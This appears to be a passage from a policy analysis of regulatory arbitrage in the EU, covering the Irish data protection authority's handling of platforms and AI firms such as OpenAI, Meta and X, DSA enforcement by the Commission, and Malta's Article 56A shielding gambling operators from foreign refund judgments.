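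None of this shows that companies moved to Ireland for its privacy regulator. Google opened its Dublin headquarters in 2003 and Facebook in 2008, long before the EU agreed on the one-stop shop. TikTok's case comes closer, because it made its Irish company responsible for European users while the Dutch authority was investigating how the app informed children about its use of their data. The Dutch authority could then punish only a violation that had already ended. It fined TikTok €750,000 for that violation in 2021 and left the rest to Ireland. No public evidence shows that TikTok made the change in order to switch regulators, and the DPC fined it much more, €345 million, over children's data in 2023.

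The record supports two of the critics' claims, that the DPC was slow and that until 2023 it repeatedly proposed less than its peers thought the law required. It does not establish why, because a small authority facing well-funded opponents in court might behave in much the same way as one that wanted to please them.

### Deadlines for lead authorities

The EU first tried to speed up the one-stop shop. In November 2025 it adopted Regulation (EU) 2025/2518, which adds procedural rules for cross-border GDPR cases and applies from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to produce a draft decision, and up to 12 more in complex cases. Simple cases can follow a shorter cooperation procedure with a limit of 12 months. The regulation also sets common conditions for accepting a complaint and common rights for both sides to be heard. The lead authority must share a summary of the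 main issues early enough for other authorities to dispute the scope of an investigation before it is nearly finished.

The WhatsApp draft took 24 months, so it would have missed the normal deadline but met the extended one. The Facebook draft that took more than three years would have missed both. The regulation does not change which authority leads, and it does not address the appeals that have kept most of the Irish fines unpaid.

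### The largest platforms move to Brussels

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, made a more radical change by dividing supervision according to the size of the service and the type of duty. The home state supervises most services, as under the one-stop shop. But services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the risks they pose to society, and only the European Commission may enforce those duties. The Commission shares power over these services' other DSA duties with the home state, which may act only until the Commission opens proceedings on the same matter. A large platform therefore cannot change who enforces its most important duties by moving from Dublin to Luxembourg. Large platforms also pay an annual fee for the Commission's supervision, whereas Irish taxpayers fund the DPC.

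The Commission had issued three fines by the summer of 2026. It fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening proceedings (Bellissens, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). One of the violations was selling a "verified" badge that misled users. In May 2026 it fined Temu €200 million, 19 months after opening proceedings. According to Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, the decision relied heavily on flaws in Temu's own 2024 risk assessment. In July, 28 months after opening proceedings, it fined AliExpress €550 million for failing to assess and reduce the risks from illegal and unsafe products (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

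These cases took about two years, compared with a median of about three for the Irish inquiries, but three fines are a small sample and the two laws require different evidence. The Commission's speed advantage also looks smaller when unfinished cases are included. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission opened those proceedings in April 2024 and took 31 months to reach preliminary findings, which Meta can still contest. The DPC produced its WhatsApp draft in 24 months.

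The Commission can also get changes without a fine. On the same day as the preliminary findings, Euronews' *Meta must make it easier to report illegal content under EU rules* (2026) reported that Meta had made legally binding commitments to simplify its reporting tools and give users more ways to challenge moderation decisions. X took longer to change its approach. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved X's compliance plan in July 2026, seven months after fining the company and two and a half years after opening proceedings.

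Even two years is far too slow for urgent harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X had its chatbot Grok undress people in photographs, producing at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children (Vergnolle, 2026, *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*). Vergnolle argues that the DSA's duties on systemic risk should have helped prevent this. If the Commission cannot enforce those duties effectively in such a clear case, it is unlikely to do better where people disagree about what counts as harmful.

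Central enforcement is also less open to outside scrutiny than it could be. The Commission did not publish its decision against X. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the decision became public when a committee of the US House of Representatives released it, and that the Commission presumes the evidence it collects should stay confidential. Outsiders therefore struggle to judge whether a slow case is complex or neglected.

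Companies also appeal against fines from the Commission. X is challenging its fine, and AliExpress says it plans to do the same. An appeal to the EU courts, unlike one in Ireland, does not automatically suspend the fine, and the company usually has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. But the Commission is a political body that also negotiates with foreign governments, which exposes it to pressure that an independent national regulator can more easily resist. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the attempt to overturn X's fine.

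## Have AI companies chosen their regulators, and what did it change?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, it had no establishment in the EU. It therefore had no lead authority under the GDPR, and each national authority could act on behalf of people in its own country. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, soon did so. OpenAI moved its European business to Dublin while the Italian case was still running, and a court later had to decide which authority should handle the case.

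### OpenAI moves to Dublin

On 20 March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of subscribers' payment cards. Ten days later the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, issued an emergency order barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI cut off access to ChatGPT there.

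Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) describes what OpenAI did to get Italy's ban on ChatGPT lifted. On 11 April 2023 the authority set nine conditions, seven of them due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object, and ask users in Italy for their age. On 28 April it reported that it had met those seven, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. One of the remaining conditions required OpenAI to agree on a public information campaign with the authority, but the company placed newspaper notices and an interview without consulting the authority first.

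Meanwhile, OpenAI incorporated an Irish company on 24 March 2023 and announced a Dublin office that September. OpenAI told users in its *Terms of Use and Privacy Policy updates* that the Irish company would provide ChatGPT in the European Economic Area from 15 February 2024. On that date the Irish DPC formally recognised the company as OpenAI's EU establishment and became its lead authority. The Garante had opened formal penalty proceedings 20 days earlier.

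The Garante continued its case, and in November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. It found that OpenAI had failed to report the data breach to it, had trained its models without first identifying a legal basis, had informed people poorly, had not checked users' ages, and had not run the earlier campaign properly. The Garante considered these violations complete before February 2024 and forwarded to Ireland the matters it thought were continuing.

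OpenAI called the fine disproportionate. According to Newsday, the company said the fine was nearly 20 times what it had earned in Italy in the relevant period, which would mean it earned little more than €750,000 there. The legal scholar Theodore Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum (2026), had also questioned the size of the fine, but thought the violations were hard to dispute.

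### The Italian fine in court

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), Rome's court of first instance, annulled the Garante's whole decision. OpenAI had raised ten objections, but the court examined only the first, which was that the Garante no longer had the power to decide. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

The GDPR does not specify what happens when a company gains an EU establishment during a case, so the court relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless another authority has already made a final decision. The Garante had lawfully opened its case in January 2024 but had not decided it by 15 February, so it should have sent the file to Dublin.

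The Garante argued that this rule covered only continuing violations. If a company had failed to report a breach in March 2023, it said, that violation was over, and opening an office in Dublin later could not change which authority could punish it. The Garante noted that the Board's opinion described its subject as "mainly" continuing violations, but the court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". The court also thought the Garante's distinction would make an authority's power to decide a case depend on a disputed point within that case, and could split one investigation between several authorities. The other authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI had already passed their files to Ireland.

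*Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), by Christakis and the Italian lawyer Giulio Monga, argues that the court took power away from Italy without showing that Ireland had gained it. Ireland's role as lead authority comes from an establishment that did not exist when the violations occurred. If Ireland cannot punish those violations either, no authority can. Christakis and Monga apply the same reasoning to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with no EU establishment that about a dozen European authorities are investigating. They say DeepSeek could end every pending case by opening a real office in the EU a month before the first fine.

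The law firm ADVANT Nctm argues instead, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), that the case has only moved to another regulator, the DPC, which will presumably deal with it. The Board's opinion supports this reading, since it provides for the case to continue before the new lead authority. People in Ireland also used ChatGPT in 2022 and 2023, and the DPC could have acted for them then, as the Garante did for Italians. It is still unclear whether the DPC can now punish OpenAI for what the company did to people in Italy before it had an Irish establishment. Christakis and Monga think the EU's Court of Justice may have to decide.

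The judgment comes from a single judge in a court of first instance and does not bind courts elsewhere. As of June 2026, the Garante could still appeal to Italy's highest court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*. But for now, the only fine that any European authority had imposed over the launch of a generative AI product no longer stands. The DPC has not published a decision on the files it received.

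Italy lost its fine against OpenAI and its second information campaign because of the company's move to Dublin. The move did not undo the changes that the emergency order had brought about a year earlier, when OpenAI revised its notices and added an age question within a month of losing access to the Italian market. Italy could still restrict ChatGPT on its own territory for up to three months under the GDPR's urgency procedure, but it could no longer punish OpenAI afterwards. That also weakens the emergency power, because a company has less to fear from an authority that can interrupt its service but must leave any penalty to another regulator.

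The judgment also favors authorities that act quickly. Almost 11 months passed between the Italian ban and the Irish recognition, and a fine issued within that time would have avoided this particular objection. An authority that now investigates an AI company with no EU establishment has good reason to decide the simplest violations first, such as a missed deadline for reporting a breach, before the company can move the case.

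### More than a letterbox

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also opened an office in Dublin. Business Post's *Anthropic follows rival OpenAI with Irish operation* quotes a spokesman who hoped that Ireland would be the company's lead establishment in the EU. That status depends on whether the Irish office actually makes the decisions about people's data.

OpenAI's move raised similar doubts. CPO Magazine reported that the company would keep sending most user data to San Francisco for processing. That does not settle the matter, because the GDPR test depends on who makes the decisions, not where the computers are. But ITPro's *OpenAI's Irish data processing move could ward off regulatory scrutiny* cites experts who wondered how much influence the American parent would keep. The Rome court did not examine this question. It relied on the DPC's recognition, so the case moved to the DPC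 because of a fact the DPC itself had supplied.

Both companies have since grown in Dublin. In July, *OpenAI expands Dublin presence with 250 new roles* (Kitson, 2026) reported that OpenAI had just over 100 employees there, planned to add 250 and was taking an 88,000-square-foot head office in the docklands. In October, OpenAI announced another 200 jobs and a laboratory to help European businesses use its models, with support from IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign investment. *OpenAI creates 200 jobs, new Applied AI Lab in Dublin* (Telecompaper, 2026) put its current staff at more than 120, so most of the 450 announced jobs have yet to be filled. Anthropic is adding about 200 jobs in the city.

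The DPC is the companies' lead authority only under the GDPR, so the press accounts of this growth that describe Ireland as their single regulator for AI in the EU are wrong. The DPC can examine whether a company lawfully trained a model on people's posts or medical records, but the GDPR gives it no general power to make Quillon test whether its model can break into a hospital's network. Testing duties like that come from the AI Act, and for the most capable models the European Commission's AI Office enforces them wherever in the EU the provider has its office.

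Ireland has also created its own AI Office, and the shared name adds to the confusion. The Irish office coordinates the 13 Irish authorities that will enforce parts of the AI Act, mostly for particular uses of AI. According to the Law Society of Ireland, an Irish official told a conference that the office has a secondary objective of promoting AI innovation in Ireland. The office does not supervise frontier models, but if it did, that combination of roles would be worrying.

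### What Ireland did about Grok and Meta

The DPC began dealing with AI before the AI Act applied. At the same conference, its commissioner Dale Sunderland said it had engaged with 180 AI products and services over four years. Most of that work is not public, but two companies' plans to train AI on their users' posts became public disputes.

In 2024 X began to train Grok on the public posts of European users, through a setting that was on by default. That August the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order, the first time it had used this power. X agreed within days to stop using European posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. In September it made the commitment permanent, and the case ended. The dispute took about a month, far less than a typical DPC inquiry.

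The settlement did not establish whether the training had been lawful. The DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a common position on AI models, which the Board adopted in December 2024. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025 and had not reached a decision by the end of the year.

In June 2024 Meta postponed training its AI on the public Facebook and Instagram posts of adults in Europe after the DPC asked it to. It revived the plan in spring 2025 with clearer notices, a simpler objection form and more time to object. The DPC noted these improvements, asked Meta to report on how well its safeguards worked, and did not stop the training, which began on 27 May 2025.

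A consumer association from North Rhine-Westphalia sued in the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training plan in Germany. It could do so because the one-stop shop binds data protection authorities but does not prevent such associations from suing in civil court. On 23 May the court refused an injunction. On a preliminary examination, it found that Meta could rely on its legitimate interest in training, and it noted that the DPC had not acted against the plan. Hamburg's data protection commissioner had begun an urgency procedure to impose a block of at least three months on the use of German users' data. He dropped it four days after the judgment because he preferred a common European approach. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein rejected a Dutch foundation's request for an injunction because the matter was no longer urgent.

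Both German attempts failed, but not because Ireland had exclusive power. The Cologne court considered the merits, at least provisionally, and the Hamburg commissioner dropped a procedure he was entitled to use. But the home authority's decision not to act clearly mattered. A host authority's three months are also of little use once training has begun, since nobody can easily remove particular posts from a trained model.

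The third dispute concerned a much more serious harm, the sexualised images that users had made with Grok. X restricted the image tools in January 2026, and the DPC opened an inquiry in February. By then the European Commission had already opened proceedings over the same images under the Digital Services Act, and prosecutors in Paris had searched X's French offices in a criminal investigation. At its usual pace, the DPC would reach a decision around 2029. X's choice of Ireland had no effect on the Commission's proceedings or the French investigation.

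In these cases the DPC achieved most when it acted before or just after a launch, and it got results through requests and a court application, not fines. This supports its claim that it prevents violations. It also means the outcome depended on how far the DPC chose to push, and some other Europeans would have pushed Meta further.

### A model of regulators and companies

Governments and companies anticipate each other's moves, and Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold have described this as a game. Within one jurisdiction it has four steps:

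1. The government decides whether to regulate AI.
2. Companies comply or evade the rules.
3. If companies evade, the government extends its enforcement, for instance to conduct abroad that has effects at home, or tolerates the evasion.
4. Companies stay or leave the market.

The game can end with no regulation, with companies complying and adapting their products, with some companies evading while others comply, or with companies leaving. Evasion is more likely when it costs less than compliance, when the government lacks the expertise or political will to close loopholes, or when enforcement needs close monitoring or cooperation across borders. Companies are more likely to comply if they expect the government to escalate.

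Four outcomes are possible between jurisdictions. Countries may keep different rules and accept some arbitrage, or they may harmonise their rules. One large market may set the standard for everyone, as the EU did when Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide. Or countries may insist on separate regimes even if companies then have to build separate products. The central trade-off in the article by Lancieri and colleagues is between arbitrage and fragmentation, because a government that closes its loopholes by insisting on its own rules makes it more expensive for companies to operate in several countries. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to act independently in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate only where the benefit is clear.

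Parts of the model fit the European cases well. X gave in once the DPC had gone to court, as the model predicts when escalation is credible. Meta held back its training and then returned with an adapted version. OpenAI left the Italian market before complying, which differs from the model's order, but the threat of losing a market worked as the model suggests. Italy brought in very little revenue at the time, so the threat perhaps worked because OpenAI expected other authorities to follow Italy's example.

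The model fits OpenAI's move to Dublin less well. It treats a jurisdiction as a single player, while the EU has one data protection law and an authority in every member state to enforce it. Moving to Ireland changed who would judge OpenAI, but the company was still subject to the GDPR. If anything, acquiring staff and assets there tied it more closely to EU law. When Italy tried to proceed against OpenAI anyway, an Italian court stopped it. A version of the model with several enforcers of the same rule would describe this better. The prediction that evasion is more common where enforcement needs cross-border cooperation would probably still hold.

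The model is also hard to prove wrong, because almost anything a company does fits one of its outcomes and it has no numerical thresholds for when one outcome should replace another. It is useful as a list of what to look for, but the European cases are not a very severe test of it.

Lancieri and colleagues go further when they write that technology companies "successfully captured the Irish privacy regulator to preclude GDPR enforcement". "Preclude" is too strong, because the regulator has fined platforms billions of euros, though often slowly and under pressure from its peers, and it took X to court over Grok. But critics have found support for the claim of capture in the 2025 appointment of Niamh Sweeney as one of Ireland's three data protection commissioners. She had worked at Meta for nearly eight years, partly as head of public policy at Facebook Ireland, which is a reasonable ground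 for concern about her independence in Meta's cases.

### Did the companies choose the regulator?

OpenAI could have had two regulatory motives for going to Ireland. It may have wanted to deal with one authority instead of 27 or more, which an office in Paris or Amsterdam would have achieved equally well. Or it may have wanted the Irish authority in particular, which would amount to choosing a softer enforcer.

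There is decent evidence for the first motive. Fortune's *OpenAI realizes that engaging with Europe, rather than threatening it* (2023) pointed out that without a European headquarters the company faced privacy complaints anywhere in the EU, and had already had trouble in Italy, Spain and Poland. OpenAI's nine vacancies in Dublin at the time included a senior lawyer, a privacy manager and an Irish policy lead. It also advertised for someone in Dublin to run its privacy work across the EU and deal with data protection authorities. Tong reported in *ChatGPT creator OpenAI to open Dublin office* that the office would not be OpenAI's European headquarters and would have no executive in charge, at least at first. Five months later it was OpenAI's establishment for the whole EU under the GDPR. OpenAI seems to have set up its legal function in Dublin before most of its business there.

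The date of OpenAI's Irish incorporation is weak evidence that the company was choosing its regulator. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) notes that OpenAI incorporated its Irish company four days after the data breach, and that the court made no finding about OpenAI's intentions. Four days is very little time to choose a country, and the incorporation came six days before the Italian ban, so it cannot have been a response to the ban. The transfer of ChatGPT's European users to the Irish company in February 2024 is more suggestive, because by then OpenAI had been dealing with the Italian investigation for almost a year.

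There is much less evidence for the second motive. OpenAI said it chose Ireland for its technology sector and because it wanted to work with the Irish government, but a company would give such reasons whatever its motive. In the same announcement, the head of IDA Ireland, the country's investment agency, called Ireland a recognised hub for "administrative, regulatory, and innovation activities". That counts regulation among Ireland's attractions, but it could refer to experienced lawyers and officials as easily as to lenient ones. CPO Magazine mentioned the favourable tax regime and the DPC's reputation for being lenient and slow.

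Tax is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's choice of Dublin than it was for Google's, because OpenAI was losing money in 2023 and a low rate on profits would have saved it little at first. The labour market is a stronger explanation, since thousands of people in Dublin have already done privacy, sales and content moderation work for American technology companies. But many of them are there because those companies came earlier, partly for the tax, and the companies' privacy specialists are there partly because of the DPC. This makes the effects of tax, the labour market and the regulator hard to separate, even in principle.

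An internal memo comparing the Irish, French and Dutch authorities would be the best evidence that a company chose its regulator. It would also be evidence if a company kept most of its European staff in Paris but gave a small Dublin office the decisions about data, or if it moved those decisions out of Ireland once the DPC became stricter. No such evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic is public. Their growth in Dublin is mild evidence against such a choice, since a company that wanted only a friendly authority would not need a laboratory and hundreds of employees there.

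The public record indicates that OpenAI wanted a single regulator and got one, and that Ireland was the obvious place for an American technology company to seek one. Whether OpenAI also hoped for leniency is unknown. The court would have overturned the Italian fine whatever the motive, because it considered only when the Irish establishment came into being.

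## What did online gambling companies gain from a Maltese licence?

In data protection, a company's home authority enforces a law that all member states share, but online gambling has no such law. The e-Commerce Directive's country-of-origin principle does not cover gambling either, so Austria may ban a game that Malta allows. Companies with a Maltese licence nevertheless served Austrian and German players for years without the local licences they needed. When courts in those countries ordered refunds of players' losses, Malta passed a law to stop its own courts from enforcing such orders.

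### A licence at the point of supply

Malta licenses online gambling at the point of supply, the place from which a company runs its service. According to the Malta Gaming Authority's *MGA Statement following Letter of Formal Notice on Article 56A*, a licensed company may serve players in other countries if it follows Maltese rules and has "a justifiable legal basis" for doing so. Malta cites Article 56 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which protects the freedom to provide services across borders, as that basis. On this view, Austria, for example, must justify shutting out a company that Malta already supervises.

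The CJEU has never accepted that a licence from one member state is enough to offer gambling in another. In *Liga Portuguesa* (C-42/07, 2009), Portugal had fined Bwin, a bookmaker in Gibraltar, for taking online bets in breach of a Portuguese monopoly. The court held that Portugal did not have to rely on Gibraltar's supervision to protect Portuguese consumers from fraud, because even a home authority can struggle to assess the integrity of an online operator. In *Stoß* (2010), a group of German cases, it held that member states have no duty to recognise each other's gambling licences while the EU has not harmonised gambling rules.

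For years after *Stoß*, operators could also argue that the Austrian or German ban was itself unlawful and that a Maltese licence was all they needed. A state that restricts gambling to fight addiction has to do so consistently, and if its ban fails this test, it may not enforce the ban against a foreign company. The judges saw reason to doubt that Germany was consistent, since its betting monopoly advertised heavily while the authorities let other addictive games spread.

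The licence thus gave a company a position to defend in court, but no right to serve customers in Austria. Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou restated this rule in April 2026. In his view, a Maltese licence is in principle valid only in Malta and in states that choose to recognise it (CJEU, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-683/24*, 2026).

Companies in Malta profited from the uncertainty while it lasted. Germany's governments took more than a decade to agree on a national licensing system, which began in July 2021, and the companies accepted German customers in the meantime. SBC News' *European Court of Justice shuts down Malta’s freedom of movement arguments* puts gambling at about a tenth of Malta's GDP.

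### Players ask for their money back

Under Austrian law, a contract with an unlicensed online casino is void, and players can reclaim their losses. German players have brought similar claims. People who could not afford a lawyer can bring these claims because some companies finance the lawsuits in return for a share of the proceeds. One of these companies, Spielerschutz Sigma, has won many of these cases in Austria. *Streit um Online-Glücksspiel vor dem BGH* (Rath, 2026) reported that Germany's Federal Court of Justice appeared ready in September 2026 to side with the players. In *BGH-Urteil zu Online-Glücksspiel-Verlusten ab 2027*, Schebitz (2026) expects the court to rule in a lead case against the bookmaker Tipico in January 2027.

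These suits don't depend on the Maltese regulator. A player can sue in a local court, which applies local law, and needs to prove little more than the losses and that the company had no local licence. Collecting the money is harder if the company keeps its funds in Malta. Under the Brussels I bis Regulation, the EU's rules on cross-border judgments, a Maltese court must normally enforce an Austrian judgment without re-examining the case. It may refuse on a few grounds, including that recognising the judgment would be manifestly contrary to Maltese public policy.

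The operators have a reasonable complaint about the refunds, because a player who can reclaim losses and keep winnings gambles without risk. *Article 56A In Action* (Mangion, 2026) reports that a Maltese court called this contradictory in January 2026. But the complaint is an argument for Austria to change its refund rules, and a company could have avoided the claims by not taking Austrian bets.

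### Article 56A

In June 2023 Malta added Article 56A to its Gaming Act, through an amendment still widely known as Bill 55. Despite the number, it has nothing to do with Article 56 TFEU except that Malta relies on one to defend the other. It requires Maltese courts to refuse to recognise or enforce a foreign judgment that meets three conditions:

- the judgment upholds a claim against a company with a Maltese gambling licence;
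- the claim rests on the illegality of the company's service in another member state;
- the service was lawful under Maltese law.

The amendment also restricts such suits in Malta itself. Vixio's *EU Aims Potentially Fatal Blow At Malta's Bill 55* (2025) estimates that the amendment protects operators from player claims worth hundreds of millions of euros.

The Malta Gaming Authority denies that Article 56A is a blanket ban. It says the article only puts Malta's long-standing public policy into law, adds no new ground for refusing judgments, and does not stop anyone from suing in other countries. The last point is correct, and Maltese courts can still enforce foreign judgments on other matters, such as an operator's unpaid rent. But the article gives judges no discretion over players' refunds, whereas the EU regulation treats public policy as an exception to be applied case by case.

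The European Commission opened an infringement procedure against Malta in June 2025. According to its *June infringements package* (2025), Malta exceeds the public policy exception by making its courts refuse these judgments systematically, and in effect reviews the substance of other countries' judgments. The Commission also objects that Malta discourages foreign players from suing there, although EU rules make a defendant's home courts the normal place to sue.

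According to the EAPIL blog post *Commission Opens Infringement Procedure Against Malta for Non-Compliance*, Malta had two months to answer the Commission's letter of formal notice. If the Commission finds the answer unsatisfactory, it may issue a reasoned opinion, and if Malta ignores that, the Commission may take Malta to the CJEU. Almost a year and a half later, Article 56A remains in force, and press and law-firm reports still describe the procedure as pending and mention no reasoned opinion.

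### A refund of €488,000

In 2022 the regional civil court in Vienna ordered Virtual Digital Services Limited, a company with a Maltese licence, to repay an Austrian player about €488,000. The player asked a Maltese court to enforce the judgment, and Malta adopted Article 56A while the case was pending. The Maltese court refused on 30 January 2026. *Maltese Court refuses recognition of Austrian gambling judgment* (Mizzi, 2026) describes the court's reasoning. Mizzi represented the company.

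The judge accepted that he could not re-examine the Austrian judgment or decide whether Austria's gambling law complied with EU law, so he considered the effect of recognising the judgment in Malta. Recognition would give legal effect in Malta to a finding that a Maltese licence was worthless for serving Austrian players. He reasoned that this would interfere with the company's right to provide services in other member states under Article 56 TFEU, which he considered fundamental to Malta's legal order, and would therefore violate public policy. Although the Austrian judgment predated Article 56A, he applied the article because he classed it as a procedural rule. He also did not think the Commission's infringement procedure justified setting aside a law in force.

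This reasoning depends on a right that the CJEU has not recognised. Article 56 TFEU gives a company no right to serve Austrian players if Austria's restriction is justified, and the Austrian court had already ruled on whether it was. The Maltese judge had said he could not reopen that question, but he answered it by assuming that the right existed.

Repealing Article 56A might not be enough to get players paid. In another January 2026 judgment, a Maltese court refused to enforce an Austrian refund ruling without mentioning the article, relying directly on the public policy exception and the freedom to provide services. MaltaToday's *Commission launches infringement proceedings over Malta's legal shielding of gaming companies* describes an earlier case in which a judge refused to enforce an order against the operator TSG Interactive on the ground that Malta's constitution ranks above EU law.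 Players have done better under another EU regulation, which has no public policy exception, and in those cases Maltese courts set Article 56A aside.

### The Court of Justice in 2026

The CJEU strengthened the players' position three times in the first half of 2026, without ruling on Article 56A.

In *Wunner* (C-77/24), decided in January, an Austrian player sued the managing directors of a Maltese operator, arguing that they were personally liable for offering gambling without an Austrian licence. The judges held that a gambler's loss occurs where the gambler habitually lives, so Austrian law governed the claim. Emiliou had advised that the EU's exception for company law did not apply, because the ban on unlicensed gambling binds everyone and is not a special duty of directors. According to Malta Business Weekly's *Gaming industry under growing EU pressure*, the Malta Gaming Authority called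 the ruling "definitely impactful" but not unexpected. The ruling could help players collect, because a director may have a house or bank account outside Malta, where Article 56A does not apply.

The April case (C-440/23) concerned a player living in Germany who lost money between June 2019 and July 2021 on slot machines and lottery bets that two Maltese companies offered online. A company that took over his claims sued in a Maltese court, which asked the CJEU whether Germany's ban had been lawful. According to FFF Legal's *CJEU Rules Member States Can Restrict Cross-Border Online Gambling* (2026), the CJEU ruled on 16 April that Germany could ban these games even though Malta had licensed them, because online gambling carries particular risks, such as constant access and the isolation of the player. Replacing the ban with a licensing system in July 2021 did not make the earlier ban unlawful.

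The CJEU also held that national courts may treat the contracts as void and order refunds. A player's claim is not an abuse of EU law merely because the player used a site with a foreign licence, though national law decides whether the player acted in bad faith. The judgment removed much of the argument that operators had based on *Stoß*, at least against Germany's old ban.

In May the CJEU considered a case about collecting a refund. An Austrian court had ordered Mr Green, another Maltese operator, to refund a player €62,878. The judgment became final in April 2022, but Mr Green did not pay. In February 2024 the player asked a court in Vienna to freeze the company's bank accounts in Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta and Sweden. An EU procedure allows this if there is a real risk that the debtor will otherwise obstruct enforcement. The player pointed out that Mr Green had ended its relationship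 with its Austrian payment provider in 2021, after earlier refund judgments, and that Article 56A now protected its assets in Malta.

The first court refused to freeze the accounts because the judgment was old and it saw no urgency. Bugeja (2026), in *CJEU Rules On European Account Preservation Orders In Cross-Border Gambling Dispute*, explains that the CJEU allowed courts to consider both facts, including conduct from years earlier. The ruling did not freeze any accounts, because the Austrian court still had to assess the risk, and freezing an account does not by itself produce a refund. But Malta's law binds only Maltese courts, so it cannot protect accounts in Dublin or Stockholm, and courts can now treat that law as a reason to freeze them.

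The case that might have decided whether Article 56A is lawful came from a dispute over legal advice. Spielerschutz Sigma had asked a lawyer whether the article would affect its business. She replied that it obviously violated EU law and that Maltese courts would not apply it. The company went on financing lawsuits, and a few weeks later a Maltese court applied the article. Spielerschutz Sigma then sued her in Vienna for damages and the return of her fee, which Illum's *Il-Qorti Ewropea ma tiddeċidix* puts at €5,000. The Viennese court asked the CJEU whether she had been right about Article 56A.

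Emiliou advised the judges not to answer, but gave his opinion in case they did. He considered the article "manifestly incompatible" with the rules on recognising judgments. A court may not refuse a foreign judgment merely because it thinks the other court misapplied EU law, and a legislature may not assume in advance that every judgment of a certain kind is wrong. He also found that the article's real purpose was to protect an industry that Malta's government calls essential to the economy. Under the CJEU's case law, economic damage to a company, an industry or the state does not justify using the public policy exception.

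On 19 November the CJEU declared the questions inadmissible. The court's *Urteil des Gerichtshofs in der Rechtssache C-683/24* (2026) explains that the lawyer's liability under Austrian law depended on whether her advice was reasonably defensible when she gave it, not on whether it was correct. In *Bill 55 debate continues after ECJ sidesteps EU law question* (Goldsmith, 2026), Felix Hohenthanner, an Austrian lawyer, said he had expected the decision and regarded it as purely procedural.

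Emiliou's opinion is a strong indication of how the CJEU would rule, but it is not binding. The question could return to the CJEU if the Commission sues Malta or if a Maltese court refers it. A Maltese court referred the April case, but the judge who refused the €488,000 refund saw no conflict with EU law to refer. Another member state could also sue Malta, though EU governments rarely sue each other.

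### Austria sets a price for entry

Austrian courts have looked for other ways to get players paid, for instance by ordering Austrian banks to pay out. The government now plans to make paying refunds a condition of access to its market. On 24 November 2026 the finance committee of the Austrian parliament approved a bill that would end the online monopoly and license several companies. APA-OTS's *Glücksspielgesetz-Novelle passiert Finanzausschuss* (2026) reports that only companies that have paid their tax debts and complied with every final refund judgment could get a licence. Companies without an Austrian licence would have to stop serving the country by the end of 2026, and the new licences would take effect in October 2027.

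The bill would also make it harder to stay in the market illegally. Internet providers would block unlicensed sites, and officials would play test games to catch them. Under the June draft, payment companies would have to block transfers to accounts on a government blacklist (Hodoschek, 2026, *Online-Monopol fällt, Entschädigungen für 20.000 Spieler, schwarze Listen*). A company that kept operating illegally after the deadline could not get a licence for 18 months. The governing parties expected more than 20,000 players to receive their money.

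A company that expects to earn more in Austria than it owes has good reason to pay, while one with larger debts could leave and keep its money in Malta. The other conditions also affect that choice. Illum reports a licence fee of €370,000, a 45% tax on gross gambling revenue, and claims for unpaid tax that may go back 20 years. In the opposition, the far-right FPÖ objects to licensing companies that broke the law, and the Greens think the bill mainly serves the gambling industry.

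Malta can delay Austria's gambling law but not veto it. When a government notifies the European Commission of draft rules for online services, other member states may object. Tupikova (2026), in *Malta Opinion Delays Austria Gambling Law Into December*, reports that Malta's objection prevents Austria from adopting the law before 7 December and obliges it to respond. If parliament passes the bill after that date without changing the withdrawal deadline, companies will have about three weeks to leave.

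### Britain licensed the customer's location

Britain had solved much of this problem 12 years earlier. Under its Gambling Act 2005, an online operator needed a British licence only if it kept gambling equipment in Britain. A company in Gibraltar or Malta could advertise to British customers and take their bets under its home licence. In November 2014, Britain switched to licensing at the point of consumption, which requires every company that serves customers in Great Britain, wherever it is based, to hold a licence from the British regulator, the Gambling Commission. A 15% tax on gambling profits from British customers followed in December.

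Gibraltar's gambling association challenged the licensing rule in the High Court and lost. Its challenge to the tax reached the CJEU, which ruled in 2017 that services from Gibraltar to the United Kingdom took place within a single member state, so the operators could not invoke the freedom to provide services. Wery (2017), in *Jeux en ligne*, thought the ruling might lead some operators to move to Malta. But a company that moved would still have needed a British licence for its British customers.

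The clearest effect was on enforcement, because the Gambling Commission could now take away the British licences of companies based abroad. This power let it collect money from them without going through a Maltese court. The Gibraltar-based operator 888 agreed to pay £7.8 million in 2017 for failing to protect vulnerable customers. Mr Green, which had not paid its Austrian player €62,878, agreed to pay £3 million in Britain in 2020 for similar failings and weak checks on money laundering.

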